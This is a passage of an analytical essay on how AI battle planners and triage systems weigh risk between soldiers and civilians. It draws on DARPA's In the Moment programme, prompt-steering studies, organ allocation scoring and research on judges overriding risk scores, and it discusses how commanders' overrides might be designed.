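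That absence could matter a great deal. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans about an imaginary war. In one version, about 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians, to avoid an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. That is 100 civilians for each soldier, compared with Luban's ceiling of one. A planner that took its weights from such a survey would give foreign civilians very little protection.

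Experts can work out what a number implies, which most voters and many officers can't. An analyst would notice, for example, that raising the middle weight in a generalized Gini function can put one unit back at a 30 per cent risk. Lawyers can rule out weights that would lead to unlawful attacks. But understanding what *k* does gives experts no special authority to say what it should be.

The people at risk have the best claim to be heard. Soldiers could choose representatives, but an army can't consult a town it is about to attack without revealing the attack. It could instead ask people who have lived through similar attacks, such as the Hawija victims PAX interviewed, how losing a home or a livelihood compares with other harms. Survivors can't consent on behalf of another town or speak for those who were killed, but they know things about displacement that staff officers don't.

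Inferring *k* from past decisions avoids asking anyone for a number. If commanders who faced the five plans always picked Plan 3, their choices would fit any *k* between 1.92 and 5.77. But people choose plans for many reasons, including habit and fear of blame, and the method treats all of them as values. The analyst also needs to know what the commanders believed at the time. Someone who looked only at the death toll in Hawija would conclude that the planners had accepted it, when they had expected no civilian deaths.

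### Copying the values of chosen people

The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme called In the Moment, which tries to build the values of particular people into software. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes the target as decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, such as which casualties to treat first. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, said that "baking in one-size-fits-all risk values won't work" because combat and what commanders want both change quickly.

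Turek's objection applies to any army that fixes *k* in advance. It is persuasive about mission aims, which change from day to day, but less so about protection, because a resident's claim not to be killed doesn't weaken when a commander changes his mind.

The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), gives two examples of how an army might use the results. Software modelled on a group of experienced medics could guide soldiers with little medical training. Software tuned to the commander of a field hospital could make decisions without anyone approving each one, and the commander would probably be held responsible for them. For its tests of the group version, DARPA expected a reference group of perhaps three to five people. They didn't have to agree, and the software had to match the largest cluster of views among them. If two of five medics agreed and the other three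 each held a different view, the software would have to match those two.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes a person's values by attributes and presents 62 triage scenarios covering six of them.

| Attribute | What a high setting means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when this seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
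| Risk aversion | Prefer a narrower range of outcomes, even at some cost to the average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Save the most people | 21 |

Some of these attributes conflict by definition. Fairness here means ignoring what patients have done, and moral desert means taking it into account, so no decision about an injured attacker and his victim can fully satisfy both.

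Later tests used other lists of attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, uses four. Merit focus is how far a medic puts patients who weren't to blame for the situation ahead of those who were. Affiliation focus is how far the medic favours patients from his own unit or close to it. The other two are concern for one's own safety, and the choice between searching for more casualties and staying with the present ones. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, which answers companies that wanted to join related research in 2025, states that there is no canonical set and that the aim is to find attributes that predict trust. That is an odd test of whether an attribute deserves a place in a life-and-death decision,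 since favouring one's own unit might predict trust very well.

### How the programme profiled people

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain the profiling in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*. A medic works through short cases, called probes, that force a choice between values. One probe has two casualties and five possible courses of action. A medic who tends to pick the patient with better odds of survival scores high on a preference for saving the most lives. Software then smooths the scores from several probes into a curve that shows how strongly and how consistently the medic holds that preference.

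The software draws the same kind of curve for an AI system and measures the difference between the two. For a medic's distribution *P* and the AI's distribution *Q*, the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if a medic favours the greater number in 80 per cent of cases and the AI does so in 50 per cent, the result is about 0.07.

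A low divergence doesn't guarantee that the AI would decide a particular case as the medic would. Two decision makers who each favour the greater number in eight cases out of ten could still disagree about four of the ten. The profiles were also rough. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and cut each scenario to six in the next.

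The first study, with ten participants, tested whether people differ enough to profile. The participants gave 28 answers in total, and experts scored each answer for willingness to withhold care, concern for patients' later quality of life and concern for the mission. The participants fell into distinct clusters. Ten people are too few to show how common each cluster is, but the result justified further research.

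### How language models were steered

Hu and colleagues steered language models with prompts, without retraining them. For each attribute, they wrote a high prompt and a low prompt, which defined the attribute and described how a person with a high or low value behaves. They ran each scenario five times with each prompt. To steer towards high fairness, the program scored each option by subtracting its low-prompt picks from its high-prompt picks. An option that the model picked four times under the high prompt and twice under the low one would score 2.

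Without either technique, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave the answer matching a given setting about half the time. With both, it did so 83.0 per cent of the time for high settings and 86.4 per cent for low ones. Steering reduced another model's accuracy on high settings, with Falcon-7B falling from 60.6 per cent to 46.5 per cent. The researchers who wrote the scenarios also decided which answer counted as fair or deserving, and at least one colleague checked each label.

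In an example from *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. A small Mistral model with no instructions about values chose to treat the thief first because he was more badly hurt. When steered towards moral desert, it chose the other person because that person had more "moral merit". On the full set of scenarios, steering by prompt raised the same model's average accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. A much larger Llama model reached only 74 per cent, so on this test a bigger model was no easier to steer. Both models are well behind those of late 2026.

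A low fairness setting means favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status, and Llama 2 matched low settings slightly more often than high ones. The technique can therefore produce a biased medic as well as an impartial one, and it includes no guidance on which to choose.

A later method separates judging the options from choosing between them. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by a contractor on the programme, explains that a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. Ordinary arithmetic then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target. If *s*(*a*) is the list of ratings for option *a*, *t* is the target and *d* is the distance between them, the software solves

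$$\min_a\ d\big(s(a),t\big)$$

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) points out that the model has to rate the options only once, and the software can then apply any target. A staff could rate the five plans and immediately see which plan each of ten officers' profiles would select. This would show how much the choice of officer matters.

But the option closest to the target may not be the best one. Suppose the fairness target is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two plans are identical except that one scores 0.5 for fairness and the other 0.9. The rule picks the less fair plan because it is nearer the target. That makes sense for imitating a moderately fair person, but a designer who wants a fair plan would have no reason to accept that choice.

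### Whom professionals would delegate to

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as willingness to delegate, and the programme's main test is based on this definition. DARPA shows medical professionals three sets of triage decisions, one from software aligned to human values, one from similar software without alignment, and one from an experienced human. The professionals say whom they would delegate to without knowing which is which. DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned software to the unaligned baseline 60 per cent of the time in the first phase and 85 per cent in the second.

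Cohn and colleagues tested 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics on two attributes, saving the most lives and patients' quality of life. How closely the software matched a participant's profile did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. They then clarified the scenarios by adding injury scores and repeated the test. A closer match now predicted both trust and delegation for saving lives, but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same answers against patterns from a larger group of people, a closer match predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. They chose this scoring method after a disappointing result, so it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

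*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the AI made the same choices as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI.

McVay and colleagues report the strongest results, from a study of 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. In forced choices, participants preferred aligned software to the baseline 85 per cent of the time, which matches DARPA's target for the second phase. Alignment was only weakly correlated with trust ratings (about 0.22), accounting for about 5 per cent of their variation. Both findings can be true because even a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice.

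Britain held its own trials using DARPA's methods in October 2025, in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl. The announcement reports no findings.

These experiments show that people are somewhat more willing to delegate decisions to software that shares their values, but not that those values are good. A medic who treats his own unit's wounded first would presumably be happy to delegate to software that does the same, but the wounded from other units had no say in the test. In the Moment aligns a system with a chosen person's values, and someone else still has to choose that person.

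Using the method in a battle planner would also make the distribution of danger depend on who is in command. This would be harder to justify than similar variation in medical triage, because medics divide help among people who are already hurt, while a planner's output determines who is put in danger.

### Deriving weights from a simulation

A planner may simulate so many situations that no commander could judge the ethics of each. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) therefore propose that the commander make judgements before and after the simulation. Beforehand, the commander approves the measures of each ethical attribute, such as harm to civilians. The software weights and combines these measures by itself as it searches, then returns a few options. The commander picks one and also judges any principle that nobody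 managed to measure.

Akay and colleagues weight each attribute by how much it varies across simulated situations, reasoning that an attribute that barely varies does little to separate the options. They conclude that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should get less weight. This confuses an attribute's importance with its usefulness for choosing between plans, since a uniformly high death toll may be the best reason to reject them all.

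Their example compares two kinds of scenario in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 has an average score of 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while Scenario 2 has 8 for force protection and 10 for proportionality. Three ways of calculating the weights give different answers.

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
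|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference from the other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

Scenario 1 ranks first when force protection's weight is above 6/13, or about 46 per cent. The choice of formula therefore determines the ranking, even though the formulas barely reflect how much force protection or proportionality matters.

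The first method even does the opposite of what Akay and colleagues intend. They want to give less weight to an attribute whose variance is similar under every option, but entropy is highest when the variances are equal, so such an attribute gets more weight. In the example, force protection gets the larger weight although its variances (7.0 and 2.5) differ by a smaller ratio than those for proportionality (1.0 and 4.0).

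The second method uses human judgement in a strange way. An expert estimates how each attribute's variance will divide between the scenarios, and an attribute gets more weight the further the simulation departs from that estimate. The expert expected 10 per cent of the variance in proportionality to come from Scenario 1, and the simulation gave 20 per cent. Because of that error, proportionality got a weight of 0.93, when it would have got zero if the expert had estimated 20 per cent.

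Akay and colleagues acknowledge that variation differs from moral importance. They assume that acceptable measures exist and that the commander has already built importance into the scale of each one. Those assumptions put most of the value judgement into the first step, where the commander must decide how many points a resident's life is worth before seeing any plan. At the end, he can choose only among the options that the weights have not excluded.

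### What people choose when asked

Two groups of experiments suggest what ordinary people might choose if an army asked them. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints* (1996), Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer on a fixed budget. The budget could cover the cheaper test for everyone, saving 1,000 lives, or the more effective test for half the population, saving 1,100. Of 568 prospective jurors, 56 per cent chose the cheaper test, as did 53 per cent of 74 medical ethicists and 41 per cent of 73 experts in medical decision making.

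Most of those who chose the cheaper test gave fairness as the reason, though it meant giving up 9 per cent of the lives that the money could save. A majority of the jurors favoured the cheaper test but a majority of the decision experts did not, so it matters whom an army asks.

Later studies by Ubel and colleagues found that the preference is fragile. In 2000 they reported that support for the broader test fell when it, too, would miss part of the population. A 2001 paper, *Preference for Equity as a Framing Effect*, found that answers also depend on how the question describes the population. People seem to value covering everyone in the group described, so an army could get quite different answers if it asked about two units than if it asked about two units and a town.

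In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested a different way of asking. The veil of ignorance is Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. In five studies, a total of 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. In one version, the group members harvested trees in a game, some on much better land than others. The assistant could either help the worst-off or raise the group's total harvest, which meant helping those already doing well.

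People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to mention fairness unprompted and to stick with their choice once they learned their position. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference. The pattern appeared both in the game and in a written version.

The same device can lead people to favour saving the most lives. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Those who first imagined that they might be any of the people affected by a dilemma were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The same reasoning favours Plan 1 or 2 in the five-plan case, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the 600 people is safest under those plans.

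Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's experiments in the 1980s suggest a compromise. Small groups had to agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew their own shares. Most chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose maximin, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. The closest equivalent for a planner would be to minimise total deaths with a cap on individual risk.

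None of these participants was choosing who might be killed in a real battle, and losing a harvest is much less serious than losing one's life. But the veil's advantage over an ordinary survey is that it makes people at home consider the position of a foreign resident. An army could tell respondents that they are as likely to live in the town as to serve in North unit, and compare their answers with those of people who expect to be safe.

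### How the United States weighs claims to a lung

Armies keep their weights secret, but the US transplant system sets similar ones in public. Since March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for sharing donated organs, has ranked patients waiting for lung transplants by a score out of 100.

| Consideration | Points available |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
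| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being a child (20) or having been a living organ donor (5) | 25 |
| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity, which can make a match harder to find (5 each) | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lung to the patient | 10 |

The previous score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant. To set the new weights, the OPTN invited transplant professionals, patients and members of the public to rate the relative importance of pairs of considerations. It used the analytic hierarchy process, which combines such comparisons into one set of weights. Dimitris Bertsimas and Nikolaos Trichakis, two of the researchers who introduced the price of fairness, worked with colleagues on software that showed how different weights would affect patients. A committee then proposed the weights, took public comments and sent the policy to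 the OPTN's board for approval.

Even so, the score disadvantaged patients with blood type O. They can accept only type O lungs, but patients of any blood type can use those lungs. The old rules had favoured patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new score dropped that preference and gave type O patients only a small part of the five points available for blood type, so other patients often outranked them for the only lungs they could use. Monitoring after the launch revealed the problem, and in September 2023 the OPTN changed the points in favour of type O patients.

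The participants had agreed that blood type should count for up to five points. The fault was in the scale that converted blood type into points, which few of them would have examined. A planner could go wrong in the same way. Suppose designers give 50 points to the average soldier's chance of survival and 50 to the average resident's. Across the five plans, the soldiers' average risk ranges from 14 to 40 per cent, which can change the score by 13 points. The residents' ranges from 0.75 to 5 per cent, which can change it by about two. Soldiers' safety therefore has about six times as much influence on the score, despite the equal weights. People who set weights should see which plans each set of weights would select, as well as the weights themselves.

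Lung patients also have ways to object that the residents of a foreign town lack. In 2017 a lawsuit by a young woman in New York led the OPTN to stop offering lungs first to patients in the donor's local area. Residents of a town under attack don't know what weight a planner gives them, and would have few courts to go to if they did.

An army could partly address this by dividing the decision. Soldiers' representatives have a good claim to a say in how danger is shared between units, since soldiers bear it. Commanders and voters at home are poorly placed to set the weight given to a resident's life relative to a soldier's, because both have an interest in setting it low. A legislature could publicly set a minimum for that weight and let an outside body, including people who investigate civilian deaths, block any secret cap that undercuts it. That body would need to see the caps, the forecasts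 and the later death counts for each group, just as the OPTN had to track the patients on its list to find its mistake about blood type. Whether commanders could still depart from numbers set this way is a separate question.

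## Deciding what people may still override

Whoever sets the weights and caps, a commander may still look at the planner's choice and want a different plan. He might give any of five reasons:

- The planner ignored how the plan spreads the danger.
- The planner's facts or forecasts are wrong.
- The designers did not foresee a situation like this one.
- The rule, or a weight in it, is wrong.
- The decision belongs to a person who has to answer for it.

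If fairness is built into the planner, a commander can no longer object that it ignored how risk is distributed. Under the aggregate rule, he could reject Plan 1 because the software gave no extra weight to North's 30 per cent risk. A planner with a priority weight of 3 gives that risk extra weight and picks Plan 3. A commander who still thinks the danger is badly spread must be disputing the rule or the facts. He must believe that 3 is the wrong weight, that the planner has left somebody out, or that its forecasts are wrong.

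### When the commander knows something the planner doesn't

Better forecasting makes a commander's doubts less reliable. Suppose the planner relies on a false fact in 20 of every 1,000 decisions. The commander notices 90 per cent of these errors, but he also suspects an error in 5 per cent of the decisions where there is none. He therefore raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so 27 per cent of his alarms are correct. If better forecasting cuts the errors to 5 in 1,000, only 8 per cent of his alarms are correct, because there are fewer errors to catch and he is no better or worse at spotting them.

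An objection based on specific new information is much more reliable than a vague doubt. If a patrol has just watched families move into a school, the commander is unlikely to be wrong. If he raises false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of sound decisions, his alarms are right 95 per cent of the time with the weaker planner and 82 per cent with the better one. Even a vague doubt may justify a delay to check, because an 8 per cent chance of a mistake that kills dozens of people is serious, but it would rarely justify switching to another plan without checking.

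Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, describe the same trade-off in notation. A risk tool predicts from recorded information *X*, such as a defendant's age and criminal history. A judge also sees unrecorded information *U*, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but is open to noise ε, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner:

$$\hat Y_{\text{machine}}=f(X)\qquad\qquad \hat Y_{\text{human}}=g(X,U,\varepsilon)$$

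An override improves the prediction only if the unrecorded information helps more than the noise harms. An army can often avoid this trade-off by entering the patrol's report into the planner and running it again. The commander needs to override on factual grounds only when there is no time for this or the software cannot accept what he knows.

In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2024) argues that armed forces have a duty to improve their commanders' predictions of harm. In his example, a commander believes that one course of action will kill ten noncombatants and another will kill a hundred. He chooses the first, but the evidence has misled him and the true figures are reversed. His choice was permissible given his evidence but impermissible given the facts. He is not to blame, but 90 more noncombatants die than if he had known the true figures.

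This is a good argument for using the best forecasts available, though Chapa does not conclude that commanders should always follow them. He wants armed forces to teach commanders how deep learning works so that they know when not to rely on it. He thinks practice with the software isn't enough, because someone can use a system skilfully without being able to predict when it will fail.

### Cases the rule did not foresee

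A rule that depends on a fixed list of facts gives the same answer in any two situations where those facts are the same. If the situations differ in some other way that calls for different plans, the rule gets at least one of them wrong. Adding the missing fact to the list fixes that pair, but not the other pairs that nobody has thought of.

Suppose 30 of South's soldiers grew up in the town and still have families there. The prioritarian sum counts these soldiers' risk of death like anyone else's, but it has no term for ordering people to attack their own families. Designers could add one after hearing of the case. A language model could read about the families in a report without special preparation, so current software is less limited by fixed lists of considerations than older planners were. But the model would still need to give this consideration some weight, and if the designers hadn't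 set one, it would in effect use a weight nobody had chosen.

The complaint about unforeseen cases therefore applies to any finite rule, though less often as the rule improves. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about courts. If algorithms can't capture what matters in individual cases, there is reason to value discretion, and people may want the power to override them when the data contain errors or the case is unusual.

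A person won't necessarily notice what a rule misses. Judges say they weigh many factors, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best fitted the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. US courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether a trademark would confuse consumers, but they also appear to use only two. A commander with ten minutes to decide will probably simplify at least as much.

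### Whether software can compute proportionality

The strongest case for human judgement concerns proportionality, the legal rule against excessive harm to civilians. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI tools may reduce proportionality assessments to "mere numerical computations" and displace ethical and legal reasoning. One of her examples is the US cut-off value for civilian casualties. She fears that commanders will make decisions that they can justify with an algorithm but that the law does not allow.

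Three arguments support this view. A captured bridge and dead residents cannot be measured in a common unit. Whether harm is excessive depends on the circumstances, but software trained on past cases assesses a new one by how closely it resembles them. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude, and a formula gives only one answer even where reasonable commanders could disagree.

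Defenders of formulas can reply that a commander has to make the comparison even without a common unit. If he approves an attack that he expects to kill eight residents, he has judged that the objective is worth at least those deaths. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) similarly argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that choosing weights requires a value judgement, and that an unweighted average is also a judgement about how much each person should count.

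Critics have a good answer to this. A commander who approves one attack commits himself only to a judgement about that attack, while a formula for "excessive" would commit the army in every future case, including those nobody has imagined. The answer is weaker against the priority weight *k*, which ranks plans that lawyers have already found lawful.

The critics' arguments also don't count against using software to forecast deaths. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends autonomous weapons, explains that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available when they decided. Lawyers call this the Rendulic Rule, after a war crimes case that followed the Second World War. A reliable forecast available to a commander would presumably be part of that information. If it showed 20 deaths in the town and he attacked on a hunch that there would be five, he would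 struggle to show that he had acted reasonably. The rule would also count against him if he followed a forecast he had good reason to think was wrong.

Rules fixed in advance also protect people from partiality and panic, because the designers choose them before they know whose friends are in which unit and while they are not under fire. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges favoured their own group or let irrelevant numbers influence them. They also describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that bail judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk of crime (mostly failure to appear in court) at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. In simulations, following an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because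 it copied their usual approach without the random variation in their decisions.

However, the law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again, so researchers could compare predictions with a recorded outcome. No later event can show whether eight civilian deaths were excessive. The bail study is good evidence for relying on software to forecast deaths and to treat North and South consistently, but it doesn't show that software can decide what is excessive.

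### Objections for the people who set the values

A commander who thinks a *k* of 3 is too high objects to every plan the weight affects, not only today's, so he should take the objection to the people who set the weight. If he acts on his own, his soldiers get a different level of protection from those under another commander.

The commander still needs some power to act on the spot. A fault in a weight may become visible only when the planner produces a strange plan. If a weight leads to an unlawful attack, he must refuse to carry it out, whoever approved the weight. In both cases he needs the power to stop the plan and report the problem, but not to substitute his own weight.

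The claim that decisions belong to an accountable person has similar limits. It would be unfair to punish a commander for an attack he had no power to stop, so anyone the army holds responsible must be able to refuse a plan. But the commander doesn't need a free choice among all the other plans, because he is just as responsible for a plan he approves as for one he designs.

Some people also value human decisions because they want those affected to have a say. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, define fairness as equal voice. They retell the story of a woman who left traffic court angry, even though the judge had dismissed her ticket, because nobody had listened to her argument. Under their definition, each of *n* people controls 1/*n* of the probability of choosing an option, and that share must go to the person's favourite. They prove that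 this kind of fairness is incompatible with fairness in outcomes.

In the five-plan case, giving everyone at risk an equal voice would raise expected deaths to about 67, compared with 36 under Plan 1. North's soldiers are safest under Plan 2, South's under Plan 1 and the 400 residents under Plan 5, so the planner would choose Plan 5 two-thirds of the time. An army can give people at risk a say with fewer expected deaths when it sets its weights. A commander's override doesn't give them a say, because he answers to his superiors and not to the town.

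### The value implied by an override

Suppose *k* is 3 and the planner may not use lotteries. It picks Plan 3, and the commander orders Plan 1 instead. Total expected deaths fall by 6, but North's expected deaths rise by 12.

If the commander accepts these forecasts and judges plans by the prioritarian sum, his choice implies a *k* below 1.92. Even if he doesn't know about *k*, his order has the same effect on the trade-off in this operation as lowering it. If a second commander with the same forecasts replaces Plan 3 with Plan 4, that choice implies a *k* above 5.77, so no single value of *k* fits both decisions.

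An override can also reflect a disagreement about facts. If the commander expects the town's deaths to far exceed the forecast under every plan, a *k* of 3 also favours Plans 1 and 2. No value of *k* explains why he chose Plan 1 over Plan 2, because their scores are identical. He may have preferred Plan 1 because North has better engineers, or because he dislikes North's officers.

The argument for deferring to planners was that overrides lead to more deaths, but his order saves six lives on average. It also makes South's soldiers and the residents safer. Only North's soldiers have grounds to complain that the order wrongs them, and their higher risk alone doesn't show that it does, because Plan 3 also puts some people at more risk than they would face under Plan 1.

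North's soldiers have two better complaints. If the army had promised to share danger according to a *k* of 3, the commander has broken a rule they relied on. He could also have saved the same six lives by tossing a coin between Plans 1 and 2, which would have given North's soldiers a lower risk before the toss than Plan 3 does. Choosing North without a draw or a good reason seems to wrong its soldiers, even though reducing the total does not. A planner allowed to use lotteries would itself choose the coin toss when *k* is 3, so overriding it would save no lives.

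### What judges do with risk scores

Courts are useful for studying overrides because many judges see risk scores and are free to depart from them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the results of the first randomised trial in the field, with 1,891 cases. Only some judges saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in bail decisions. These judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly from those of the other judges, and this held across race and gender.

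Following the tool more closely would probably not have helped. When Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them, the tool made more errors than the judges did and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail. Frequent overrides can therefore be a sign of a poor tool as well as of stubborn users.

Some people override much better than others. In a 2025 study of 62 judges, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some outperformed the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address did little to predict misconduct. An army would find it hard to identify its better overriders this way, because a commander makes far fewer comparable decisions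 than a bail judge.

The clearest evidence of unequal burdens comes from Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that judges in the study were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time.

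Leniency toward young defendants may not be an error. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that the judges were considering more than the risk of reoffending, and that choosing which outcome to predict is a value judgement. Mercy could be a good reason to depart from a score, but it is hard to think of a comparable justification for giving Black defendants longer sentences.

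Military overrides could produce the same kind of pattern even if each one saved lives. Suppose the planner picks Plan 3 in 100 similar operations, and commanders override it in 30, ordering Plan 1 in 24 of these and Plan 2 in six. Each override reduces expected deaths by six, but the average risk per operation becomes 19.9 per cent in North and 13.5 per cent in South. An even split would have made it 17.4 and 16 per cent. A split at least as uneven as 24 to six would happen by chance only about once in 700 times. An investigator who looked at each override separately would not see this pattern.

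The court studies provide little support for the opposite fear, that people will approve whatever a machine recommends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance. But judges don't have to keep up with a planner that offers new options within seconds. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks.

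### Four ways to design an override

An army can limit what commanders may change, or let them change anything and check their decisions. The table shows what four designs allow when the planner has picked Plan 3 with *k* at 3 and the commander wants fewer deaths overall.

| Design | What the commander can do | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over a single plan | Reject Plan 3 and get the next-ranked plan, Plan 4 | 48 |
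| Authority to change weights only | Lower *k* below 1.92, which leads to a draw between Plans 1 and 2 | 36 |
| Override with recorded reasons | Order Plan 1 and explain why | 36 |
| Review after the fact | Order Plan 1 and face an inquiry later | 36 |

If the commander vetoes Plan 3, the planner falls back on Plan 4, which scores slightly better than Plans 1 and 2. Soldiers' deaths then fall from 34 to 28, while the town's rise from 8 to 20. A single veto therefore helps a commander who mainly wants to protect his own soldiers, but not one who wants fewer deaths overall. A better fallback would be to postpone the attack or refer it to a higher commander. Unlimited vetoes would amount to a free choice, since rejecting Plans 3 and 4 leaves Plans 1 and 2.

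If the commander may change only the weights, it is harder for him to favour one unit. The formula treats North and South alike, so he can't use *k* to send North in particular. He also has to accept the new weight in later operations, provided the army stops him from changing it back an hour later. The weakness is that he can't use weights to correct the planner's facts. If he knows that a bridge has collapsed, he would have to distort *k* until the planner happened to choose another route.

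If a commander records his reasons for an override, the army can test their factual claims before the attack. Suppose he orders Plan 1 because he thinks the forecast of deaths in the town is too low. If he expects twice as many deaths, the army can rerun the planner with that figure, and it will also favour Plans 1 and 2. If he expects 1.3 times as many, the planner still picks Plan 3, so his stated reason doesn't explain his order. Officers might learn which reasons pass the test, so someone also has to compare their claims with what patrols and investigators find afterwards.

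The army should also ask commanders for reasons when they accept a plan, at least in a sample of cases. Otherwise accepting a plan is easier than overriding it, and a commander's signature can hide the planner's mistakes. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes a similar problem in *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 Virginia case in which a defendant appealed after a risk score lengthened the recommended sentence. The appeal court upheld the sentence because the judge had full discretion between two and ten years, and it did not ask how much the judge had relied on the score.

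Strict limits on overrides may move discretion elsewhere. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where new algorithms tended to shift discretion to less visible parts of the work. A staff officer who couldn't override a planner might instead raise a forecast or leave a plan off the list. The record therefore has to include changes to the inputs as well as to the chosen plan.

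Reviewing overrides afterward causes the least delay in battle, but it can't help the people a bad override has killed. Using Chapa's distinction between evidence and facts, investigators should judge the commander on the evidence he had and the army's rules for overrides on who actually died. Only a review of many operations could reveal that 24 of 30 overrides had sent North into danger.

These designs work better together than alone. Whoever is responsible for an attack should always be able to stop it, since stopping it usually carries less risk of abuse than choosing who goes instead. Replacing the plan could require a reason that the planner can test, or a second officer's agreement when the objection is moral and no forecast can settle it. Weights would change only between operations. Stopping an attack can also get people killed, for example by leaving another unit surrounded, so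 reviewers should examine vetoes as well.

### What military policy requires in late 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a planner that only recommends which unit should attack. The people who carry out the plan must still obey the law of war.

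The directive is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as pending. The deadline fell in early September, and the 2023 wording still applies unless a new version has replaced it.

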